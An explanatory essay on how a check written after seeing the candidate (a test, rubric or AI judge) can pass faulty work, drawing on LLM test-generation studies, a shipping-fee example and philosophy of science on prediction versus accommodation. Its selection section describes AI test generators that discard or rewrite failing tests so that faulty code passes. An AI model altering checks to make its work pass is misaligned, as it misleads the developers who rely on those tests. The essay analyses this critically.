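# How seeing the candidate answer first biases the checks written for it

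## Checks, candidates and what the check's writer has seen

A check is anything that yields a verdict on a piece of work, such as a software test, a list of grading criteria or a reviewer's decision. It should measure the work against what somebody asked for. But a writer who has already seen the work may mistake what it does for what was asked, and the resulting check can pass a wrong answer. Software testers have known about versions of this problem for decades. It matters more now that AI systems write programs, the tests for those programs and the reviews of both.

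Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 or more and charges 5 for shipping on all others. A programmer implementing this rule mistakenly makes shipping free only when the total is *more than* 50. The program still charges 5 for shipping on an order of 20 and ships an order of 80 free. It is wrong only for an order of exactly 50, where it charges 5 instead of nothing.

Two testers each write a test for that order. One reads "50 or more" in the shop's rule and enters 0 as the expected charge. The other reads "more than 50" in the program and enters 5, because that is what the program will charge.

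| Test for an order of exactly 50 | Faulty program (charges 5) | Corrected program (charges 0) |
|---|---|---|
| From the shop's rule: expected charge 0 | fails | passes |
| From the program: expected charge 5 | passes | fails |

The second test is worse than no test. It passes today, so nobody learns of the fault, and it will fail when someone repairs the program, which makes the repair look like the mistake. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call a test fault-enforcing if it passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one.

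The *candidate* is the work being checked. Here it is a program, but it could be an essay, a proof or a legal summary. The *specification*, such as the shop's rule, states what the work should do, and its author writes it independently of any candidate. The *oracle* is the part of a test that states the expected result. In *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) divide a unit test (a test of one component of a program) into a prefix, which brings the component into the state to be tested, and an oracle. Both testers in the shop wrote the same prefix, an order of 50, but different oracles.

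Open-ended work has no single expected value, so graders often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Suppose the shop wants a notice that explains its shipping charges. A grader who works from the rule might require the notice to promise free shipping "from 50", but one who has just read a faulty notice might require "over 50", and the faulty notice would then get full marks. A *judge* is a language model that grades or compares answers, with or without a rubric, and its verdict is also a check.

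*Exposure* means that the check's writer had access to the candidate, or to the work that led to it, before settling the check. A *fitted check* is one whose content depends on the candidate in a way the specification does not justify. Exposure does not always lead to a fitted check. A tester who reads the program and still puts down the correct answer, 0, had exposure but wrote a good test. Some dependence is legitimate, since a test has to call the program's functions by their actual names. A *blind check* is written from the specification alone, without exposure. A *false pass* occurs when a wrong candidate passes its check, whatever the cause.

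### The oracle problem

The difficulty underneath is that someone has to know the right output before a test can mean anything. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and define it as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. In their notation an oracle $D$ accepts or rejects an observed behaviour $a$, and $G$ is the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. $D$ is sound if everything it accepts really is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct:

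$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \quad \text{(sound)}, \qquad G(a) \Rightarrow D(a) \quad \text{(complete)}.$$

A false pass is a failure of soundness. The second tester's oracle fails both conditions because it accepts the wrong charge, 5, and rejects the correct charge, 0.

Nobody has $G$ except in trivial cases, so testers use substitutes. One is to look for crashes, which are wrong under almost any specification, but the shipping program never crashes. A written specification would settle the matter, but Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners do not often write one. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats oracles as heuristics that help testers reach a decision but sometimes mislead them. Specifications can mislead too, since the shop's owner may have written "or more" by mistake.

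The program under test is always available, and test-generation tools used it as their oracle well before language models arrived. The widely used generators EvoSuite and Randoop run the code and record what it does as the expected result. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, point out that this assumes the present code is correct. That assumption is often tolerable in regression testing, which aims to detect when a later change alters existing behaviour, but the resulting tests are useless for finding out whether the behaviour was right in the first place.

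Language models seemed to offer a solution because they can read a requirement in plain English. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models write oracles from business requirements alone, without source code or example inputs and outputs. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program, as a blind check should. But according to the research roadmap *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% of approaches to AI oracle generation include the program under test in the prompt, usually to help the model understand what it is testing.

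There is a case for that default. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) compared several prompting methods and amounts of code, and found that prompts containing the whole class under test (the unit of code to which the tested function belongs) gave the most consistently accurate oracles. Code can also help a tester choose inputs, as in the shop example, where a tester who reads the program sees a threshold at 50 and knows to try 50. Copying the expected result from the program does harm only when the program is wrong. Checks exist to catch those programs, but an average over mostly correct code can hide the harm.

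### What a model has in its context

A human tester is exposed to something by reading it, and a language model by having it in its context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The context window is separate from the training data, the much larger body of text the model learned from beforehand.

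A model writes its output piece by piece, and everything already in the context influences each piece. If a user asks a model for the shipping program, gets the faulty version, and then asks for tests in the same conversation, the line with "more than 50" is part of what the model uses to work out the expected charge for an order of 50. The shop's rule is there too, but it conflicts with the program, and nothing in the conversation shows that the program is the one that's wrong. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) give this mechanism as one reason why errors in generated code reappear in tests written after it. The direct way to keep the model from seeing the faulty program is to ask for the tests in a *fresh context*, a new session that contains the specification and nothing from the earlier conversation.

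Problem-solving experiments isolate the effect of earlier text on what a model writes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems with one or two wrong draft solutions, and told the models to verify each draft before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. They also tested the models on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression worth 24, because they could measure the structural similarity between its solutions. The new solutions were more similar to the wrong draft than solutions the same models wrote without seeing it. Explicitly warning the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

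The size of the drop varied widely between models. On a hard subset of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from about 52% to 17.5%. GPT-5 went from 88.75% to 88.13%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in long tasks, where models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Increasing model size alone did not remove the effect, but letting a model reason at length before it answered reduced it.

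The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from competition problems, which are fully stated and have one right answer, and Cheng and colleagues told their models to look for errors in the draft. A request for "tests for this code" carries no such warning and arguably invites the model to describe the code. The figures therefore don't show that strong models can safely read a candidate before writing its tests.

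Machine-learning researchers often use *contamination* to mean that a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. When a candidate contaminates a check, the leak instead runs from the answer to the check, usually through the context, and it can happen even when the question is new to every model.

### Three routes to false agreement

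A test suite may pass the faulty shipping program for any of three reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

The first is exposure. The tester reads the program and copies its threshold, as in the example.

The second can happen even when the tester has never seen the program. The tester reads the shop's rule carelessly, takes "50 or more" to mean "over 50", and writes 5 as the expected result. The programmer has independently made the same mistake. People do this when a rule is easy to misread. It is a particular worry when one model writes both the program and the check, because it tends to interpret the rule the same way both times. Hiding the program from the tester doesn't prevent these shared mistakes, which limits any scheme for blind checking.

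Selection is the third source of bias. Suppose a tool writes ten blind tests from the shop's rule, including the one that expects a charge of 0 for an order of 50. When the tool runs them against the program, only that test fails, so the tool discards it as badly written. The nine remaining tests are correct, but the faulty program passes them all because the only test that exposed the fault is gone. Charoosaei and colleagues contrast this with the practice of a developer, who investigates a failing new test to find out whether the fault is in the code or the test. AI test generators commonly assume the code is correct and either discard the failing test or repair it. In the shop example, discarding the test leaves the suite with no test for an order of 50, while repairing it changes the 0 to a 5 and turns a blind test into a fault-enforcing one.

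Real workflows mix the three. An AI agent that writes the program, writes the tests in the same session and keeps editing until everything passes is open to all of them. An observer could not tell which one had affected the tests from the final passing suite alone, so separating them takes a controlled comparison. To isolate exposure, Konstantinou and colleagues used the same faulty programs and the same model throughout, and varied only what the model had in its context when it wrote the tests. Tests written with the faulty code in context caught about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests written from the task description alone. The model's own tendency to misread the task was present in both conditions, so it could not by itself explain the difference.

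### AI systems on both sides of the check

It is hard to determine how often the same system now produces both the work and the check, but AI is commonly used for each. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, showing that the share of pull requests (proposals to change a program) that began with an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools, surveyed 1,149 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) and found that 90% used AI to help write new code, 75% to generate tests and 55% for code review.

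*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey that bears more directly on the overlap. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The figure does not distinguish an agent that reviews its own work within one session from a second copy that starts with a fresh context, and the two can differ greatly in how much they have seen of the work that led to the candidate.

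The AI companies work this way themselves. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, according to its *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it can merge, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a retrospective analysis, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes the review system that the company runs on nearly every pull request, in which humans still decide whether to approve a change.

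In the survey Kerner reports, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer in that last group would approve the shipping program because it passes the test that expects a charge of 5.

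## How much a pass is worth when the check was fitted to the answer

A pass is evidence that a candidate is right only to the extent that right candidates pass more often than wrong ones. If a test suite passes every program, its verdict carries no information, however many tests it contains. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds it reads:

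$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. When it equals 1, a pass leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose that 40% of the programs a model writes are faulty and that every correct program passes its tests. Before testing, the odds that a program is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If blind tests catch 25% of the faulty programs, the rate that Konstantinou and colleagues measured, then 75% of faulty programs pass and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A pass therefore raises the odds to 2 to 1, so a third of the passing programs are faulty. With the 14% they measured for tests written after the faulty code, the share is slightly higher, at about 36%.

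| Tests | Faults caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Faulty share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 25% | 1.33 | 33% |
| Exposed | 14% | 1.16 | 36% |
| Always pass their own candidate | 0% | 1 | 40% |

Both suites were weak because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept faults that are hard to expose, so 33% and 36% are close even though the blind tests caught nearly twice as many faults. With easier faults, the same proportional loss in detection would raise the faulty share of passing programs far more. If blind tests caught 90% of faults and exposure cut that to about 50%, the share would rise from 6% to 25%.

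The assumption that every correct program passes probably makes the blind tests look better than they are. A tester who works only from a description may guess wrong about a detail it leaves open, and so fail a correct program. If blind tests failed 10% of correct programs and still passed 75% of faulty ones, the likelihood ratio would drop to 1.2 and 36% of passing programs would be faulty, so blind tests would have no advantage over exposed tests in this example.

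The pass rates in the formula are for the whole procedure of writing a check for a candidate and then running it. The test that expects the shop to charge 5 on an order of 50 would fail every correct program, so if that same test were run on every program, a pass would be evidence against correctness. But a tester who copies the expected charge from each candidate would have written 0 for a correct program. Every program passes under that procedure, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

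### How far exposure can move a score

Working out a likelihood ratio requires knowing which candidates are faulty, and outside an experiment people usually don't know. A different comparison needs no such knowledge. Collect several candidates for the same task, each with the check that somebody wrote for it. Score every candidate on its own check, then on the checks written for the others, and compare the two averages. If the checks depend on the candidates, the averages can differ, and information theory limits by how much:

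$$\left|\,\text{average on own check}-\text{average on another's check}\,\right|\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

This holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including a plain pass (1) or fail (0). $I$ is the *mutual information* between check and candidate, given the task. Roughly, it measures how much reading the check helps someone guess which candidate it came with. It is zero if the check and candidate are statistically independent given the task, as when two people write them separately from the same specification. Because it uses natural logarithms, $I$ is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

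For a precise definition, let $P$ be the distribution of candidates $c$ paired with their own checks $k$, and let $Q$ be the distribution after someone shuffles the checks among candidates for the same task. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the two:

$$I=D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{c,k}P(c,k)\,\ln\frac{P(c,k)}{P(c)\,P(k)}$$

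The limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event differ by at most $\sqrt{D(P\|Q)/2}$. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) contains a short proof. Take an event with probability $p$ under $P$ and $q$ under $Q$, and consider only whether it happens. The divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is

$$d(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

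At $p=q$, $d(p\|q)$ is zero and has zero slope. Its second derivative in $p$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is at least 4, so integrating twice gives $d(p\|q)\ge 2(p-q)^2$. Recording only whether the event happened discards detail, which can't increase a divergence, so $D(P\|Q)$ is also at least $2(p-q)^2$. Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

The bound on events also applies to average scores. For each threshold $u$ between 0 and 1, "the score is above $u$" is an event, so its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$. The average score is the area under the curve of those probabilities as $u$ runs from 0 to 1, so the averages under $P$ and $Q$ also differ by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$.

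With $I=0.02$ nats, the gap is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so if candidates average 0.80 on their own checks, they average between 0.70 and 0.90 on one another's. With $I=2$ nats, the limit is 1, which allows any gap.

In the shop example, suppose half the programs are faulty and each tester writes one test, for an order of exactly 50. Some testers copy the expected charge from the program, and the rest take it from the shop's rule.

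| Testers who copy | $I$ in nats | Largest possible gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

When everybody copies, each program passes its own test but only half of the shuffled ones. The whole leak is the answer to one yes-or-no question, namely which threshold the program uses. A much larger leak can be harmless. A test suite that imitates the program's comments and variable names gives away a great deal about which program it came from without changing a single verdict. (Function names are a nuisance in this comparison, because a test that calls a function by one program's name for it will crash on another program. The task has to fix those names in advance.)

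### The same limit in data analysis and machine learning

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit of this form for analysts who choose what to report after looking at their data. One of their imaginary analysts, Alice, correlates 2,000 genes with weight change and reports the highest correlation. Another, Bob, first drops the half of the genes with the lowest average activity, then picks the highest correlation among the rest. Russo and Zou bound the average error of the reported number by $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $\sigma$ describes how widely each result varies by chance and $I$ is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the results. For quantities between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{I/2}$.

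If Alice had chosen her gene in advance, $I$ would be zero and so would the bias. If an analyst picks the largest of $m$ independent results that are all pure Gaussian noise, $I$ is $\ln m$ nats, and the actual bias approaches the limit as $m$ grows. Bob's glance at the averages should add less bias than his final pick, since it tells him little about the noise in any one correlation. The bias can therefore depend more on what someone looks at than on whether they looked. Someone who runs blind tests on a candidate and keeps only the ones it passes is in Alice's position, because the selection depends on the candidate even though the individual tests don't.

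Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to machine learning, where a model usually does better on the data it learned from than on new data. Their central lemma covers any pair of dependent quantities, so applying it to the candidate and the check also gives the limit for checks directly. In their setting, learning from $n$ independent examples shrinks the limit by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This reduction does not apply when the writer of a check sees only one candidate.

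Xu and Raginsky also note that adding noise to the data, or erasing part of it, before running the algorithm limits how much information the algorithm can extract. The same reasoning applies to a tester who sees only a summary of the candidate. If the summary has $k$ possible values, the tester can learn at most $\ln k$ nats from it. This guarantee is weak even when the summary is a single yes-or-no fact, because $\ln 2$ nats still allow a gap of 0.59.

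The limit restricts the size of the gap but not its direction. Seeing the candidate can also make a check more likely to fail it. If the faulty program's threshold prompts a tester to try an order of 50 and the tester writes the correct charge, the check still depends on the program, but the program fails it. Konstantinou and colleagues found signs of both effects. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, but they often triggered the faulty behavior at the lowest rate. Reading the code may have helped the models choose inputs but made their expected results less accurate.

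A check can be wrong even when the gap is zero. If a programmer and a tester work separately but both tend to misread the shop's rule, the mutual information is still zero. The faulty program may pass most tests, even though it passes its own no more often than anyone else's.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether evidence supports a theory less when the theorist built the theory to fit it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, uses the standard terms, in which a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them and *predicts* them if it fits them without having been designed to. The worry about fitted checks is similar, because agreement between two things is easy to get when somebody made one from the other.

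The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who gave successful predictions special weight, and John Stuart Mill, who found it strange that any scientific thinker would. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. He argued that prediction looks better than it is because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some prior reason for it. That reason provides the extra support, so a lucky guess gains none from having come first.

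Timing alone seems to be the wrong test. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet it counts as strong evidence for general relativity, apparently because he didn't build the theory around it. Cases like this led Elie Zahar and John Worrall to ask instead whether the theorist used the evidence to construct the theory. If not, the evidence is *use-novel*. Worrall later changed the question to whether the theorist *needed* the evidence. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes in an experiment. Those fringes then support the theory with that wavelength filled in only if something else supports the idea that light is a wave. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in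 itself.

Deborah Mayo thinks that whether evidence was used to construct a claim is also the wrong criterion for judging how well it supports the claim. In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), she contrasts two responses to the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports, and nobody gave them much credence. Investigators traced an identification number on a piece of the bombers' van to the man who had rented it. Both the callers and the investigators fitted a claim to facts they already had, but the investigators' method would have been unlikely to point to him if he had not rented the van.

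Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, turns this into a requirement she calls severity. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and the procedure that produced the fit would very probably have produced a worse one were the hypothesis false. The second condition requires a small $P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})$, the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Mayo applies it to the procedure, and the pass rates for checks have to be understood the same way.

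On her account, the claim that a hypothesis built from the data is bound to fit "no matter what" can mean that it will fit whatever the data are, or that it will fit even if it is false. Suppose a teacher averages a class's exam scores and announces the result as the class average. The announcement will fit whatever the scores are, but it would not fit if it were false. A test made by copying a program's output will fit whatever the program does, whether or not the program is right. Iseda, in *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, grants that evidence used in building a hypothesis can sometimes test it severely, but denies that severity matches intuitions about good tests better than use-novelty does.

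Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already seen, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, where the theory fits accidents of the data along with the real pattern. In one of their examples, someone reads 150 centimetres off a tape measure and concludes that her desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nothing is wrong with her belief, even though she formed it after seeing the data. A test can likewise safely take function names from the program it checks, but if it takes its expected results from the program, it copies the program's mistakes too.

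In *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, Collins (1994) denies that prediction has any intrinsic advantage, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he accepts that learning that a theory predicted its data can reveal something about the theory. In Patrick Maher's example, one person correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, another recites the same 99 results afterwards, and both then call the hundredth. The first person deserves more trust about the hundredth toss because the advance calls suggest a reliable method. Marc Lange replied with a variant in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The difference in trust then nearly disappears, since anyone can see the pattern that the hundredth call relies on.

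Lange's variant also applies to checks. It plainly follows from the shop's rule that an order of exactly 50 ships free. This criterion is equally good whether a tester writes it before or after reading the faulty program, and the program fails it either way. In Worrall's terms, the tester doesn't need the program to arrive at it. A reviewer who doesn't know how a check was written can therefore ask which line of the specification supports each criterion. This method is less useful when the specification is vague. If the shop asks for a "clear" notice, a grader who has just read one may decide that "clear" means whatever that notice does.

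Inspecting the tests also doesn't reveal what the writer left out. Tests for orders of 20 and 80 both follow from the shop's rule, and the faulty program passes them. If the tester left out 50 because the program made that case look settled, seeing the program biased the suite even though every test in it is correct. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, defend prediction on the ground that scientists never have perfect knowledge of their theories and evidence, so a successful prediction gives an assurance that inspection alone may not. A reviewer looking at the tests for 20 and 80 is in a similar position. Both tests are correct, so the reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the program influenced the choice of tests without knowing that the tester had read it.

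## Tests that AI models write after reading the code

To write a test from a program, a language model chooses an input, works out what the program returns, and records that value as the expected result. Given the shop's faulty program, a model might choose an order of 50, because the program compares the total with 50 and faults often occur at such boundaries. It then traces the code and finds that the condition "more than 50" is false for 50, so the program returns 5. The test is therefore `assert shipping(50) == 5`, where `assert` is the Python command that raises an error if the statement after it is false.

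The model chooses a good input and traces the code accurately, but then wrongly treats what the program does as what it should do. Better tracing doesn't help, because even a perfect trace reproduces the program's fault, and a model that can run the program doesn't need to trace it.

In 2024 experiments, Konstantinou and colleagues asked a model why it had rejected a correct assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result. The model answered that the method "is expected to return -2", apparently because the deliberately altered code in its prompt returned that value. Models don't always explain their answers accurately, but this one had plainly judged the assertion by the code's behavior.

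### Triggering a fault and detecting it

A test can run straight into a fault and still miss it. Suppose a test uses input $x$ and expects the result $e$, and let $f(x)$ and $p(x)$ be what the faulty and the correct program return. The test *triggers* the fault if the two programs behave differently on its input, and *detects* the fault if it also has the right expected result:

$$\text{triggers: } f(x)\neq p(x) \qquad\qquad \text{detects: } f(x)\neq e \ \text{ and } \ p(x)=e$$

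| Test of the shop's program | Faulty program | Correct program | Triggers | Detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 80, expects 0 | passes | passes | no | no |
| Order of 50, expects 5 | passes | fails | yes | no |
| Order of 50, expects 3 | fails | fails | yes | no |
| Order of 50, expects 0 | fails | passes | yes | yes |

When a test suite triggers a fault but doesn't detect it, the test's expected result is wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found that about a third of the hard faults in AI-written code escaped this way. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs for benchmark tasks, and 73,785 were faulty. The researchers dropped the faults that were easy to expose and kept the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066. They built test suites from a pool of model-written tests, adding tests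 until each suite matched the whole pool on lines run, branches run or mutants caught (mutants are copies of a program with a small deliberate fault). On average, these suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

The test generator may explain part of this shortfall, because by default it has the model correct tests that it classifies as invalid. If these include tests that fail on the faulty program, the correction removes tests that had detected a fault.

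To test how much seeing the code had affected the results, Hamidi and colleagues kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the program, and had the models write new expected results from the task description. In suites chosen for catching mutants, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for GPT-5-mini on one benchmark, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. Detection did not change in suites chosen for line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues say they expected this because only the assertions had changed, which is puzzling because detection depends on assertions. The average gain is therefore hard to interpret. Still, no group of rewritten suites detected more than about 30% of the faults, even though the models had inputs known to expose them. Exposure to the code probably accounts for only part of the gap, since the models also had trouble working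 out the right answer from a description.

### The same faults with and without the code

In July 2026, Konstantinou and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing the code first. They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Only GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned at length before answering. The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems. HumanEval+ has 164 short problems, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 more realistic ones that use 139 software libraries. Every task comes with a description, a correct program and reference tests.

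The faults were mistakes that the models had made themselves. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the description, with a setting that encourages variety, and the researchers ran them all against the reference tests. They discarded programs that crashed and scored the rest for difficulty:

$$D = 1-\frac{\text{reference tests that fail}}{\text{all reference tests}}$$

A program that fails 1 of 20 reference tests scores 0.95. The researchers excluded any program that failed more than half of its tests, then kept the highest-scoring one for each task. The programs they kept were right on most inputs and wrong on a few, like the shop's program.

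The models then wrote tests from the description alone, from the code alone, or from both, each time in a new session. They could fix tests that didn't compile but couldn't change expected results to match the program's output. Another condition imitated an ordinary coding session, in which a user asks for a program and then for tests in the same conversation. To keep the faults identical, the researchers inserted the chosen faulty program into the conversation as if the model had just written it.

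This experiment produced the detection rates given earlier, about 25% in a fresh context and 14% after the models saw the faulty code. Seeing the code therefore made them miss more than two-fifths of the faults they could otherwise have caught. The detection rate fell for every model, and the table shows the drop in percentage points from the result for the description alone.

| Model | Code beside the description | Code earlier in the conversation | Summary first | Reasoning first | Self-check afterwards |
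|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

The last row is the mean of the five figures above it. The paper's own means of 11.7 for the conversation and 13.4 for reasoning first don't match its figures for the individual models. All 25 differences are statistically significant.

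Showing a model the description alongside the code does little to correct the bias, at least for faults this hard. Tests written from the code alone fell 15.1 points short of tests written from the description alone, and adding the description to the code recovered only 1.9 of those points. That gain was not statistically significant for any model.

### Better prompts and longer test suites

The last three columns of the table show techniques that developers of testing tools use to get better tests. In all three, the model sees the code. In the first, it summarizes the program in plain language before writing tests. This technique had the largest average loss, perhaps because a faithful summary of a faulty program makes the fault look like a requirement. For example, a summary of the shop's program would include the rule that orders over 50 ship free.

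With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first reasons about the expected behavior. GPT-4.1-mini did much worse with it than with the plain prompt, and the other models changed little. With chain-of-verification, the model drafts its tests and then answers questions meant to expose errors in them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini each recovered 1.5 points, while the other three models lost slightly more than before. All three techniques give the model more chances to think about the program but no new information about its purpose.

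Konstantinou and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations of why the blind suites caught more faults. The blind suites were not longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from descriptions alone and 7,789 with self-checking, but the larger suite caught fewer faults. The blind suites did not run more of the code either, since nearly all suites written with a description ran between 95% and 99% of the lines. The blind suites also often triggered fewer faults, so the most likely remaining explanation is that their expected results were better. This is an inference by elimination, because the researchers did not check the expected results directly.

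Real requests are often vague, so good descriptions might have given the blind tests an unfair advantage. The researchers repeated the comparison on MBPP with three weakened versions of each description. One left out details, another used vaguer words, and the third altered the syntax and formatting. Blind tests written from these versions still outperformed tests written from the original description plus the code, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points respectively. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original.

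That result may not carry over to private software. MBPP has been public since 2021, so a model may recognize a problem from a vague description and fill in the rest from memory. Ma and Eisty had models use business requirements to write expected results for real bugs, and found no detectable linear relationship between how ambiguous a requirement was and how accurate the results were. They suspect that whether the model had seen similar behavior in training matters more. A model has probably never seen this shop's shipping rule. If the rule said only that "large orders" ship free, a tester who couldn't see the program would have to guess how large an order must be.

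The experiment also doesn't measure a drawback of blind tests. It counted a fault as detected if at least one test in the suite detected it, but the same suite may contain other tests with wrong expected results, which would fail even on a correct program. A developer has no correct program to compare with, so the list of failures alone doesn't show which tests are wrong.

### Correct code as an answer key

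An older paper, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), did measure how often the tests themselves are wrong. In its experiment, 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote tests for 470 Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, which has harder problems. The models saw the task description, the code or both, and the code was sometimes incorrect. The table shows the share of tests that passed on the correct program.

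| What the model saw | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Description and correct code | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Description and incorrect code | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| Incorrect code only | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% |

If the code is correct, a model can copy its output to get the right expected result. Correct code helped slightly on HumanEval and MBPP and made little difference on APPS. Incorrect code lowered accuracy by 21 to 29 points compared with showing the model only the description.

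On HumanEval, showing the code raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the code was correct and lowered it by 21.2 points when it was faulty. By a rough calculation, showing the code therefore improves average accuracy only if fewer than about 9% of programs are faulty. The threshold is about 12% on MBPP, and there is none on APPS. Even below these thresholds, accuracy still falls on the faulty programs.

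Blind tests were also unreliable. Between a fifth and a third of the tests written from descriptions alone were wrong, and only 36% to 57% of the suites contained no wrong test, so roughly half of the suites would have failed a correct program. Newer models probably do better, but a team that used blind tests from these models would have spent a lot of time on false alarms. When Huang and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong blind tests on HumanEval, 99% had a wrong expected result and 1% had an unsuitable input.

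Huang and colleagues disagree with the 2026 study about how much a description helps. Adding one to incorrect code did not make the tests more accurate, as the last two rows show, but it raised the share of faults that the tests detected from 53% to 75% on HumanEval and by about 21 points on the other two collections. Detection was then only 4 to 7 points lower than with the description alone. The choice of faults may explain the difference between the studies. Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, and one good test is enough to expose a program that is wrong on many inputs. A description that corrects a few tests in each suite is therefore enough to catch such a program, but it rarely helps when only one input reveals the fault.

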